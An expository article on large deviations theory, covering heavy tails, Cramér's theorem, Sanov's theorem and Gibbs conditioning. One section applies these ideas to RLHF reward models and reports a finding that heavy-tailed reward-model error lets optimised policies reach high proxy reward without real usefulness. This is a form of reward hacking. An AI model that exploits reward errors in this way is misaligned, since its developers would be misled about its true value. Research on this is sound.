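# Many small deviations or one big jump: how rare large sums arise, and what this says about optimised rewards

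## Two ways for a sum to become large

Many quantities are sums of random parts. An insurer's loss for the year is the total of its claims, and a candidate's exam mark is the total of the marks on each question. Probability theory treats each part, called a summand, as a random variable. It usually starts with the case where the summands are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Most of the time the total is close to its expected value. Large deviations theory studies how improbable an unusually large total is, and what the summands look like when one occurs.

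A sum can become large through a collective deviation, in which all the summands contribute a little extra, or through a single big jump, in which one summand is enormous and the others stay ordinary. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary poll of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. The obvious explanation is that many of the students are around six feet tall, and that one of them is a minor celebrity with about a million followers. Wierman calls the collective pattern the "conspiracy principle" and the single jump the "catastrophe principle".

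A sum of two terms is enough to show the same thing. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of two people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres and two people whose combined wealth is $36 million. The most likely split of the heights is 2.05 metres each, but one person in the second pair probably has most of the money.

### Light, heavy and subexponential tails

Height and wealth differ in how quickly extreme values become improbable. The tail of a random variable X is the probability P(X > x). Every tail falls to zero as x grows, but at very different speeds. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, includes three standard cases. The tail of a Gaussian (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1 falls roughly like exp(-x²/2). The tail of an exponential distribution with mean 1 is exp(-x). The tail of a Pareto distribution is (m/x)^α,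 where m is the smallest possible value and α sets how fast the tail falls. At x = 10, the Gaussian tail is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and the exponential tail about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the tail of a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 2 is still 0.01.

The tail also determines how far past a high level a variable is likely to land. Taleb notes that a Gaussian variable that has passed four standard deviations is on average only slightly beyond four. For a power law, the average is a multiple of the level. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2, it is always twice the level.

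The exponential distribution marks the border between light and heavy tails, and the moment-generating function defines that border exactly. This function maps s to the expectation of exp(sX). For positive s, exp(sx) grows exponentially in x, so the expectation is finite only if the tail shrinks fast enough to offset that growth.

A distribution is light-tailed if its moment-generating function is finite for some positive s. The usual example is human height, which is approximately Gaussian. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has the moment-generating function exp(s²/2), which is finite for every s. The exponential distribution with mean 1 is also light-tailed, but its moment-generating function, 1/(1 - s), is finite only for s below 1.

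A distribution is heavy-tailed if its moment-generating function is infinite for every positive s. Nair and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to having a heavier tail than any exponential distribution. Income is the usual example, and they point out that people who earn ten times the average income are far easier to find than people who are ten times as tall as the average. The Pareto distribution is the usual model for income. Its tail shrinks only as a power of x, and exp(sx) eventually outgrows any power of x, however small s is, so the expectation diverges.

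The moment-generating function is a useful criterion because it turns sums into products. For n independent copies of X, the expectation of exp(s · total) is the single-copy function raised to the power n, which yields an upper bound on the probability of a large total. For light-tailed summands, the bound implies that the probability of the average exceeding its mean by a fixed amount falls exponentially in n. Cramér's theorem sharpens this result with its rate function. For heavy-tailed summands, the moment-generating function is infinite, so the bound gives no information.

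Heavy-tailed distributions are a very broad class, and most results about single big jumps concern a slightly smaller one. A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008), in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, trace the notion to a 1964 paper by Chistyakov. They explain that, for any distribution, the probability that at least one of the two copies exceeds a very high x is about twice the probability that a given one does. The definition therefore means that the sum exceeds x about as often as the larger copy alone does. With n copies, the limit is n instead of 2.

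Exponential summands fail the condition, and Pareto summands meet it. For two exponential summands with mean 1, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) is (1 + x)exp(-x), which is 1 + x times P(X₁ > x). This ratio is 11 at x = 10 and 101 at x = 100, and it grows without bound. When x is large, most sums above x occur without either summand exceeding x. For two Pareto summands with m = 1 and α = 2, a given summand exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, and the sum exceeds 100 with probability about 2.1 in 10,000. The ratio is therefore about 2.1, already close to its limit of 2.

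File sizes on computer systems, another quantity that people often model with a Pareto distribution, are a familiar subexponential case. If two randomly chosen files together take up an extraordinary amount of space, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The log-normal distribution, whose logarithm is Gaussian, is subexponential too. Every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed. The converse is false, but Foss and colleagues consider practically all the heavy-tailed distributions that occur in applications to be subexponential. (Some authors use "subexponential" for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential, which is nearly the opposite meaning.)

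### The cost of a large total

These definitions classify tails but don't explain why one kind should produce collective deviations and the other kind jumps. Most of the explanation comes from how densities combine. Write the probability density of a summand as exp(-c(x)), so that a larger c(x) means a lower density. Because the densities of independent summands multiply, their values of c add. Among all the ways to divide a total t among n summands, the one with the smallest sum of these values therefore has the highest density.

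In an even split, each summand contributes t/n, and the negative log-probability is n·c(t/n). For a single jump, it is about c(t), since the other summands only have to take ordinary values. A proof sketch in *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) shows why the others add so little. It requires one summand to exceed the target by a small margin and the sum of the rest not to fall far below its mean. By the law of large numbers, the second condition is nearly certain to hold when there are many summands.

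The curvature of c determines which way gives the smaller total of c over the summands. If c is convex, its slope increases, so moving a little from the larger of two unequal summands to the smaller reduces c for the larger by more than it raises c for the smaller. Further transfers keep lowering the total until the two are equal. If c is concave, its slope decreases, so moving a little from the smaller to the larger lowers the total, and further transfers keep lowering it until one summand holds everything. If c is a straight line, as for the exponential distribution, no transfer changes the total.

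With two summands and a total of 10 the costs are as follows (constants that are the same for both routes are left out):

| Density proportional to | c(x) | Even split, 5 + 5 | One jump, 10 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(-x²/2), standard Gaussian | x²/2, convex | 25 | 50 |
| exp(-x), exponential | x, linear | 10 | 10 |
| exp(-√x), for x ≥ 0 | √x, concave | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The Gaussian row can be checked directly. The sum of two independent standard Gaussians is Gaussian with variance 2, so its density at 10 is proportional to exp(-10²/4) = exp(-25). The joint density of the even split has the same exponential factor. The joint density of the arrangement with one jump is lower than that of the even split by a factor of exp(25), or about 70 billion.

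The third row is much less lopsided. The costs differ by 1.31, so the single jump has a density only about 3.7 times that of the even split, and intermediate splits such as 8 + 2 are far from negligible. The difference grows with the total. At a total of 1,000, the costs are 44.7 for the even split and 31.6 for the single jump, and the factor is about half a million. A single jump can therefore be the usual source of enormous totals of some quantity and still be hard to detect in totals that are merely large.

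Frisch and Sornette (1997) give this accounting in a physics paper, *Extreme deviations and applications*. They keep the number of summands n fixed and let the total t grow. They write each summand as t/n plus a deviation and expand the total cost in powers of the deviations. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations must sum to zero. The second-order term is half the curvature of c at t/n times the sum of the squared deviations, so when the curvature is positive, every departure from equal shares raises the cost. Under a condition somewhat stronger than convexity (x² times the curvature must grow without limit), the scatter around t/n becomes small compared with t, and they describe the summands as "democratically localized". For power-law tails, the cost is a multiple of log x, which is concave, and one term dominates the sum.

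Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, gives a simple version for two summands. He fixes their total at exactly d and follows the first summand's share of it as d grows. For densities proportional to exp(-x^a) on the positive numbers, the share converges to one half if a is above 1, and to 0 or 1 with equal probability if a is below 1. At the boundary, a = 1, the density is exponential and the share is uniform between 0 and 1.

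The cost comparison is a guide rather than a theorem, because it compares the density at single points and ignores how many similar arrangements surround each of them. For example, Taleb remarks that two 3-sigma events are likelier than one 6-sigma event (sigma being the standard deviation). The costs are 9 and 18, which suggests a factor of exp(9), or about 8,100, while the exact tail probabilities give about 1,850. The comparison gets the direction right but the size only roughly right. A cost function can also be convex over one range and concave over another, and then which route has the lower cost depends on the size of the total and the number of summands. The curvature of c also doesn't exactly match the division into light and heavy tails, since some light-tailed densities have a concave cost.

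### Learned rewards as sums

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that developers train to obtain a high score, once there is a measure of how far training has moved the system. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

the average, under P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes each outcome than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and exchanging P and Q generally changes it. Replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time is a move of 0.37 nats. Shifting the mean of a standard Gaussian by m is a move of m²/2 nats, and for independent variables the divergences add. So shifting two Gaussians by 5 each takes 25 nats and shifting one of them by 10 takes 50,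 the same figures as in the table.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are the next pieces of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a pre-trained base model and collect human judgements of its outputs. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the policy to score highly on it. Training normally maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the base model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

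The reward model is never completely accurate, because the data are limited and the people who supply them have biases. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward that training optimises, V is the true value that the developers want, and X is the error. A very high U can come from a large V or a large X, and it matters which. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero from the base model while being no more useful than that model. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without bound as developers relax the KL penalty.

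## Cramér's theorem and the rate function

For light-tailed summands, the moment-generating function gives upper bounds on the probability of a large average. Cramér's theorem shows that the best of these bounds decays at the same exponential rate as the probability itself, and it gives a formula for that rate.

Take n independent copies of a random variable X with mean μ, and let S be their sum. The law of large numbers implies that the average S/n approaches μ as n grows, so the probability P(S ≥ na) tends to zero for any a above μ, but the law doesn't give the rate. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a bound that falls like 1/n, but this is far larger than the true probability when the summands are light-tailed. The central limit theorem gives a Gaussian approximation to S for large n, but this is reliable only within a few multiples of √n of the mean nμ, whereas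 na lies much further out, at a distance of n(a - μ).

The Gaussian approximation can greatly underestimate the probability of a large sum. Suppose that 100 independent waiting times each have an exponential distribution with mean 1. Their total has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so a total of 200 is ten standard deviations above the mean. The Gaussian approximation gives a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ for a total of at least 200, but the true probability is 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 240 million times larger.

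Harald Cramér encountered this problem in insurance, where the total is a year's claims and the insurer cares most about extreme totals. The theorem comes from his *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, which he presented in Geneva in 1937 and published in French in 1938 (Hugo Touchette translated it into English in 2018).

### The theorem

Write Λ(s) for the natural logarithm of the moment-generating function, Λ(s) = log E[exp(sX)], and define

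I(a) = sup over s of [sa - Λ(s)],

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. Suppose that Λ(s) is finite for every s. Then, for every a above μ,

(1/n) log P(S ≥ na) → -I(a) as n → ∞.

P(S ≥ na) equals exp(-nI(a)), up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any exponential in n. Here I is the rate function, which Poisat (2025) describes in *Introduction to Large Deviations* as the cost of a deviation.

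The theorem can hold even when Λ is not finite everywhere. Cramér assumed that Λ is finite on some interval around zero and that at least part of the law of X has a density. Wischik, in *Cramér's Theorem*, gives a short proof that uses only the first condition. This version covers the exponential distribution with mean 1, for which Λ(s) is infinite when s ≥ 1. Cerf and Petit (2010), in *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R*, drop both conditions. They prove that, for independent copies of any real random variable, the limit exists and equals minus the supremum of sa - Λ(s) over s ≥ 0.

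The Legendre transform turns Λ into I and can be understood from a graph. The curve Λ(s) passes through the origin with slope μ and bends upwards. The line sa also passes through the origin, and because its slope a is greater than μ, it rises above the curve just to the right of the origin. I(a) is the largest vertical gap between the line and the curve. The line and the curve have the same slope where the gap is largest, so the s that maximises the gap solves Λ′(s) = a. If a equals μ, the line touches the curve at the origin and never rises above it, so I(μ) = 0. As a increases above μ, the line gets steeper and the largest gap grows.

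### The upper bound

Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative random variable reaches a level b to at most its mean divided by b. For positive summands one could apply it to S directly, but the result is μ/a, which doesn't even depend on n. The proof applies it to exp(sS) instead, for some positive s. Since exp(sS) reaches exp(sna) exactly when S reaches na,

P(S ≥ na) ≤ exp(-sna) E[exp(sS)] = exp(-n[sa - Λ(s)]).

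The last step holds because, for independent summands, E[exp(sS)] is exp(nΛ(s)).

Every positive s gives a valid bound, but some are much tighter than others. For the 100 waiting times and a = 2, the bound is exp(-21.2) at s = 0.25, exp(-30.7) at s = 0.5 and exp(-11.4) at s = 0.75. With s = 0.25, most of the expectation of exp(sS) comes from totals around 133, which don't reach 200. With s = 0.75, most of it comes from totals around 400, which are much rarer than totals of at least 200. The best choice is s = 0.5, where most of it comes from totals around 200.

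Choosing the best s gives the Chernoff bound, P(S ≥ na) ≤ exp(-nI(a)), which holds for every n, not only in the limit. The supremum in I(a) also runs over negative s, but Wischik shows that these make no difference. Jensen's inequality gives Λ(s) ≥ sμ, so sa - Λ(s) is at most s(a - μ). This is negative when s is negative, while s = 0 already gives zero.

### The lower bound

The other half of the proof shows that the probability is not much smaller than the bound. This is harder, because limit theorems describe typical behaviour and the event S ≥ na is atypical. The solution is to replace the distribution of the summands with one under which an average of a is typical, and then work out how much the replacement changed the probability. This method goes back to Esscher's 1932 paper on insurance risk.

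The replacement is exponential tilting, which multiplies the density of X by exp(sx) and divides by E[exp(sX)] to keep the total probability at 1. A positive s gives more weight to large values and less to small ones. The tilted law has mean Λ′(s), so the s that gave the best upper bound, which solves Λ′(s) = a, moves the mean to a. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* works this out for the exponential distribution, which stays exponential under tilting. If the original mean is 1, the tilted mean is 1/(1 - s), so s = 0.5 doubles it.

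Now let all n summands follow the tilted law. Poisat looks at the event that S lies between na and na + b√n, for some fixed positive b. Under the tilted law S has mean na and fluctuations of order √n, so by the central limit theorem the probability of this event tends to a positive constant. Returning to the original law multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(-sS + nΛ(s)). Since S is at most na + b√n in the chosen range, this factor is at least exp(-n[sa - Λ(s)] - sb√n). For large n, therefore,

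P(S ≥ na) ≥ (a positive constant) × exp(-nI(a) - sb√n).

When we take logarithms and divide by n, the constant and the √n term vanish as n grows, leaving -I(a), the same as in the upper bound.

This argument needs an s with Λ′(s) = a, which doesn't always exist. If a is the largest value X can take, tilting brings the mean to a only in the limit s → ∞. But the average can then equal a only if every summand does, so the probability is P(X = a)ⁿ. For some light-tailed laws, Λ′ is still finite at the point where the moment-generating function becomes infinite, so tilting can't raise the mean above a certain value. The theorem still holds, but above that value the rate function continues as a straight line.

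### The rate as a distance between laws

The tilted law also gives the rate a meaning that doesn't involve sums. Let P be the law of X. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) proves that for a above μ, the rate I(a) is the smallest KL divergence D(Q‖P) among all laws Q with mean at least a.

When a tilted law Q with mean exactly a exists, the proof rests on an identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem. For any other law R with mean a,

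D(R‖P) = D(R‖Q) + D(Q‖P).

Since D(R‖Q) is positive, R has a larger divergence from P than Q does. Tilting therefore raises the mean to a with the smallest possible divergence from P, which is I(a) nats. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.37 nats from a fair coin, and the probability of getting 90% heads in n tosses of a fair coin falls roughly as e^(−0.37n).

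### Three rate functions

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², Λ(s) is μs + σ²s²/2. Its slope is μ + σ²s, which equals a at s = (a - μ)/σ². Substituting this value gives

I(a) = (a - μ)²/(2σ²).

For a fair coin, count heads as +1 and tails as -1. The moment-generating function is (exp(s) + exp(-s))/2, and the transform gives

I(a) = ((1 + a)/2) log(1 + a) + ((1 - a)/2) log(1 - a)

for a between -1 and 1. Outside this range the rate is infinite, because the average can't go there. At a = 1 the second term counts as zero and the rate is log 2, as it should be, since the probability of n heads in n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ. A share of 90% heads corresponds to a = 0.8, where the rate is 0.368.

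For the exponential distribution with mean 1, Λ(s) is -log(1 - s). Its slope 1/(1 - s) equals a at s = 1 - 1/a, so

I(a) = a - 1 - log a.

At a = 2 this is 1 - log 2, about 0.307. With n = 100 the probability is therefore of order exp(-30.7).

All three summands have standard deviation 1 if the Gaussian is a standard one, so their rates are easy to compare:

| Average above the mean by | Gaussian | Fair coin (±1) | Exponential |
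|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.131 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 2.000 | infinite | 0.901 |

Close to the mean, the rates nearly agree because the rate function's curvature there is 1/σ², whatever the distribution, as Touchette's review *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) explains. Keeping only the quadratic term in the rate function's expansion around the mean gives the Gaussian approximation of the central limit theorem. Further out, the rates depend on the whole distribution. The Gaussian rate keeps growing quadratically, while the exponential rate becomes almost linear, with a slope approaching 1, the value of s at which the moment-generating function becomes infinite. So even among light-tailed summands, a heavier tail makes large averages much more likely.

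### The factor in front

exp(-30.7) is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 26 times the true probability of 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is consistent with Cramér's theorem, which concerns only the limit of (1/n) log P. A factor of 26 changes that quantity by only 0.03 when n is 100, and even a factor as large as exp(√n) would not change the limit. Such factors do matter when estimating the probability itself.

Cramér's 1938 paper already supplied much of the missing factor. Bahadur and Rao later proved a more general version, and *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012) traces parts of their result back to him. If the law of X has a density, then for large n

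P(S ≥ na) ≈ exp(-nI(a)) / (s τ √(2πn)),

where s is again the solution of Λ′(s) = a and τ is the standard deviation of the tilted law. For the waiting times s is 0.5 and τ is 2, so the denominator is √(200π), or about 25.1. The formula gives 1.88 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 2% too high.

The √n comes from converting from the tilted law back to the original one. This weights each total S by a factor proportional to exp(-s(S - na)), so only totals within a few multiples of 1/s above na contribute much. Under the tilted law, S spreads over a range of order √n, so the probability that it falls in that fixed-width strip is proportional to 1/√n.

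Coin tosses need a different constant because their total can take only evenly spaced values. Probabilists call such variables lattice variables, and *Total progeny in killed branching random walk* (2009) notes that they strictly need a separate analysis. The factor multiplying exp(-nI(a)) is still of order 1/√n. For 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, exp(-nI(a)) is 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the true probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

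### When the moment-generating function is infinite

For heavy-tailed summands, Λ(s) is infinite for every positive s, so the upper bound is useless. Tilting also fails, because exp(sx) times the original density has infinite total mass and can't be normalised. The version of the theorem that Cerf and Petit prove still applies. It gives a rate of zero for every a above the mean, because the supremum of sa - Λ(s) over s ≥ 0 is zero, attained at s = 0.

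A zero rate means that the probability of a large average falls more slowly than exp(-cn) for every positive c. As long as the mean is finite, the law of large numbers holds, so this probability still tends to zero and large averages become rare as n grows.

Take Pareto summands with smallest value 1 and α = 3, which have mean 1.5 and finite variance. When n is at least 14, the average of n summands reaches 2.5 if the first summand exceeds 1.2n and the others average at least 1.4. For large n the second condition is almost certain to hold, and the first condition has probability (1.2n)⁻³. Dividing the logarithm of this probability by n gives -3 log(1.2n)/n, which tends to zero, so the rate must be zero. The actual probability P is roughly n⁻², because any of the n summands can be the large one. That is about 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 100 million for n = 10,000. Although the event becomes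 much rarer, (1/n) log P rises from about -0.09 to about -0.002.

A finite variance therefore doesn't guarantee a positive rate. Touchette's review gives the example of a two-sided power law whose averages obey the central limit theorem but have a rate function that is zero everywhere. Requiring more finite moments wouldn't guarantee a positive rate either. *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables* (Brosset, Klein and colleagues, 2021) studies stretched-exponential upper tails, for which every power of the positive part of X has a finite mean but E[exp(sX)] is infinite for every positive s.

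For light-tailed summands, however, the rate above the mean is always positive. If Λ(s) is finite for some positive s, then sa - Λ(s) is zero at s = 0 and has positive slope a - μ there, so it is positive for small positive s. The rate above the mean is therefore positive exactly when the tail is light.

For a positive heavy-tailed variable such as income, the probability that a sample's average is well below the mean falls exponentially as the sample grows, while the probability that it is equally far above the mean falls more slowly. The moment-generating function is finite for negative s, because exp(sx) is then at most 1, so applying the theorem to -X shows that unusually low averages have a positive rate.

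### From sums to a general theory

Before Cramér, Khinchin in 1929 and Smirnov in 1933 obtained results for coin tosses, as Brosset and colleagues recount. Cramér treated a much wider class of summands, but few mathematicians built on his work until the 1960s. In 1966 Varadhan gave the subject a common framework, and he received the 2007 Abel Prize for his unified theory of large deviations.

The framework applies to any sequence of random quantities, not only to averages. The sequence satisfies a large deviation principle with speed vₙ and rate function I if the probability of landing in a set A is approximately

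exp(-vₙ × the smallest value of I on A).

The precise definition requires an upper bound for closed sets and a lower bound for open sets, because the limit need not exist for every set. For instance, the probability that the average of n tosses of a ±1 coin equals zero is positive when n is even and zero when n is odd.

Cramér's theorem is the case where the speed vₙ is n. For some heavy-tailed sums, the rate is zero at this speed, but a slower speed gives an informative rate function. For stretched-exponential tails that fall like exp(-q x^r), *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* gives the speed as n^r.

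Only the smallest value of I on A appears in the formula, because outcomes with a higher rate are exponentially less probable and their contribution soon becomes negligible as n grows. Poisat compares this to the principle of least action in physics, because the least improbable way for the event to happen dominates the others.

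## The Gibbs conditioning principle

Cramér's theorem gives the probability that 100 waiting times with mean 1 add up to at least 200, but it doesn't describe the waiting times when this happens. All of them might be about twice as long as usual, or 99 might be ordinary and one might last about 100. The Gibbs conditioning principle shows that light-tailed summands produce the large sum collectively, as in the first case.

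Let P be the law of X, with mean μ, and let a be above μ. Let Q be the tilted law with mean a, whose density is proportional to exp(sx) times the density of P, where s solves Λ′(s) = a. Conditional on the average of all n summands being at least a, the joint law of any fixed number k of them approaches that of k independent draws from Q as n grows. For large n, each summand therefore has mean close to a, and the value of one gives almost no information about another.

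### Exponential and Gaussian summands

Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, calculate the exact law of one summand, given the total, for exponential and Gaussian summands. For n exponential summands with total t, their result gives

P(X₁ > x | S = t) = (1 - x/t)ⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 100 and t = 200, this is close to exp(-x/2), the tail of an exponential distribution with mean 2:

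| x | Original tail, exp(-x) | Tail given a total of 200 | Tilted tail, exp(-x/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.370 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0062 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

The tilted law is accurate for the values that occur in practice but greatly overestimates the probability of very large values, which the fixed total makes harder to reach. Conditioning on a total of at least 200 instead of exactly 200 changes little, because totals that pass 200 exceed it by only about 2 on average.

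Given a total of 200, the largest of the 100 waiting times has mean 10.4, about 5% of the total. For exponential summands, the shares X₁/S, ..., Xₙ/S are independent of the total S, so the waiting times given a total of 200 are distributed like those given a total of 100, with each one doubled. When the total is 100, the largest has mean 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2. The probability that one waiting time makes up more than half of the total is 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸.

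This is consistent with the uniform share in the case of two exponential summands, since the formula gives exactly that law when n = 2. Whether there are two summands or many, every way of dividing the total has the same density. With many summands, however, the divisions in which one waiting time takes half of the total fill only a minute part of the space of all divisions.

If n standard Gaussian summands are conditioned to have average a, each one is exactly Gaussian with mean a and variance 1 - 1/n. The tilted law is Gaussian with mean a and variance 1. Tilting multiplies exp(-x²/2) by exp(sx), and completing the square gives a multiple of exp(-(x - s)²/2), so the curve moves right by s and keeps its shape. If 100 standard Gaussians average 1, which is ten standard deviations above the expected average, the largest has mean 3.5 instead of the usual 2.5, because every summand has in effect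 increased by 1. In the exponential case, tilting also doubles the standard deviation, and long waiting times increase more than short ones.

### Why the conditional law is the tilted law

Van Campenhout and Cover's proof for a general law uses the change of measure from the lower bound in Cramér's theorem. Replacing P by Q multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(sS - nΛ(s)). This factor depends on the outcome only through S, so it is constant among outcomes with S = na and cancels when one conditions on that event. The conditional law is therefore the same whether the summands come from P or from Q.

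Under Q, an average of a is nothing unusual, so conditioning on it should have little effect. With q for the density of Q, the conditional density of X₁ at x is

q(x) × [density at na - x of the sum of n - 1 draws from Q] / [density at na of the sum of n draws from Q].

Both sums have a spread of order √n, and both densities are evaluated near their peaks. Shifting by a fixed amount x hardly changes such a wide density, so the ratio tends to 1 and q(x) remains. The same calculation with k summands gives the product q(x₁)···q(xₖ).

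### Sanov's theorem

That proof starts from the tilted law and verifies it. A different argument, which goes back to Boltzmann, derives the tilted law by counting the possible outcomes. It is based on the empirical distribution of a sample, which gives each value the fraction of the n summands that take it. For a variable with finitely many values, this is a histogram.

Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, goes through the count. If the values have probabilities P₁, ..., P_D, a sample with n₁ copies of the first value, n₂ of the second and so on has probability

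[n!/(n₁!···n_D!)] × P₁^(n₁)···P_D^(n_D).

Stirling's approximation to the factorials turns this probability into exp(-nD(R‖P)), up to a factor that changes only as a power of n, where R is the histogram with shares nᵢ/n. The probability of a given histogram therefore decays exponentially in n, at a rate equal to the histogram's KL divergence from the original law P.

Suppose that 100 throws of a fair die add up to 450, an average of 4.5 instead of 3.5. Two of the histograms that give this total are very different. The first has 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes. The second has 10 throws of each face from one to five and 50 sixes, as if 60 throws had come out evenly and the other 40 had all been sixes. By the exact multinomial formula, the first is about 87,000 times as probable as the second. Their divergences from the fair die are 0.179 and 0.294 nats, so the exponential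 estimate of the ratio is exp(11.5), or about 100,000. With 1,000 throws in the same proportions, the exponent would be 115.

Sanov's theorem (1957) extends the count from single histograms to sets of laws, including laws with densities. For a set Π of laws that satisfies mild conditions,

(1/n) log P(the empirical distribution lies in Π) → -(the smallest D(R‖P) among laws R in Π).

If Π is the set of all laws with mean at least a, the event on the left is that the average is at least a. Suppose that a single law in Π has the smallest divergence. The probability that the empirical distribution lies in Π but at least a fixed distance from this minimiser then decays at a faster exponential rate than the probability of the whole event. Given a high average, the empirical distribution is therefore close to the minimiser with probability tending to one. *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov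 Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) credits Vasicek with the name "conditional law of large numbers" for this result.

All orderings of a given sample are equally probable, so its histogram determines the joint distribution of the first k summands. They are like k balls drawn from an urn that holds the n sampled values. When n is much larger than k, drawing them is nearly the same as drawing independently from the histogram. Grendar, in *Gibbs Conditioning Extended, Boltzmann Conditioning Introduced*, attributes this argument to Csiszár.

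### The minimiser is the tilted law

The law with the smallest divergence is the tilted law, and its divergence is Cramér's rate I(a). This follows from the identity that resembles Pythagoras' theorem, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let R be any law with mean m, and write Qₛ for the law that results from tilting P with parameter s. By the definition of tilting, log(Qₛ(x)/P(x)) = sx - Λ(s). Splitting the ratio R/P into (R/Qₛ) × (Qₛ/P), taking logarithms and averaging under R gives

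D(R‖P) = D(R‖Qₛ) + sm - Λ(s).

When R and Qₛ both have mean a, sm - Λ(s) equals D(Qₛ‖P), which gives the Pythagorean identity. For every s with finite Λ(s), D(R‖P) is at least sm - Λ(s), and the best choice of s gives

D(R‖P) ≥ I(m),

This is Kullback's inequality. Since I increases above μ, laws with a mean above a have a larger divergence than the tilted law. Cramér's theorem is thus Sanov's theorem with a constraint only on the mean. The same minimisation makes the tilted law optimal for training with a KL penalty.

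For the waiting times, the inequality shows how much less likely a big jump is than many small deviations. The exponential law with mean 2 has a divergence of 0.307 nats from the exponential law with mean 1. Leaving 99% of the waiting times unchanged and adding 100 to the other 1% also gives a mean of 2, but with a divergence of 0.94 nats. Over 100 summands, these divergences correspond to factors of exp(-31) for the exponential law with mean 2 and exp(-94) for the law with big jumps.

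The proof also works when the constraint is on the average of a function h(X) rather than of X itself. Yu states the identity for any such function, and the tilting factor is then exp(s·h(x)). Van Campenhout and Cover give an example with velocities that are uniform over a cube. Given the average squared speed of many such velocities, a single one approximately follows a Gaussian law, cut off at the faces of the cube.

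### How many summands the principle covers

Csiszár, in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, proves a bound that covers all n summands at once. Let J be their joint law given that S ≥ na, and let Qⁿ be the law of n independent draws from Q. Then

D(J‖Qⁿ) ≤ -log P(S ≥ na) - nI(a).

The right side is the gap between the true probability and the Chernoff bound, on a logarithmic scale. For the 100 waiting times, this gap is 33.93 - 30.69 = 3.24 nats, or about 0.03 nats per summand. The factor in front of exp(-nI(a)) makes it grow like half the logarithm of n, so the gap per summand tends to zero.

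The bound also limits the error for a block of k summands. *Deviations Bounds and Conditional Principles for Thin Sets* (Cattiaux and Gozlan, 2018) uses a lemma of Csiszár's, by which this error is at most the gap divided by the number of complete blocks of size k that fit into n. For ten waiting times out of 100, the error is at most 0.32 nats. So k can grow with n, as long as k log n becomes small compared with n.

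Independence fails when k is a fixed share of n. For example, a known total and 99 of the 100 summands determine the last one exactly. In the Gaussian case, the sum of any k summands has variance k(1 - k/n) given the total, whereas the sum of k independent draws from Q has variance k. For half of the summands, the variance is therefore half of what independence would give. The divergence from independent draws is about 0.003 nats for the joint law of a tenth of the summands and about 0.097 nats for half of them, and it does not shrink as n grows. Each summand still looks like a draw from Q, but the total of a large block varies less than it would under independence, because the block and the remaining summands must add up to the fixed total.

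The largest summand also depends on all n summands, so the principle for a fixed k doesn't determine it. The figure of about 10 for the waiting times comes from the exact conditional law.

### From Boltzmann to Csiszár

In 1877 Boltzmann considered how the molecules of an ideal gas share a fixed total energy. He looked for the most probable frequencies of the possible energies and found that these frequencies contain a factor that falls exponentially with energy. That factor is an exponential tilt with a negative s, and temperature sets its strength. Gibbs, in his 1902 book, used the same exponential form for a small system in contact with a much larger heat bath. According to Cheng, Qian and Zhu (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions*, Gibbs didn't derive this form but wrote that it "seems to represent the most simple case conceivable". They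 point out that the modern principle, despite its name, follows Boltzmann's reasoning.

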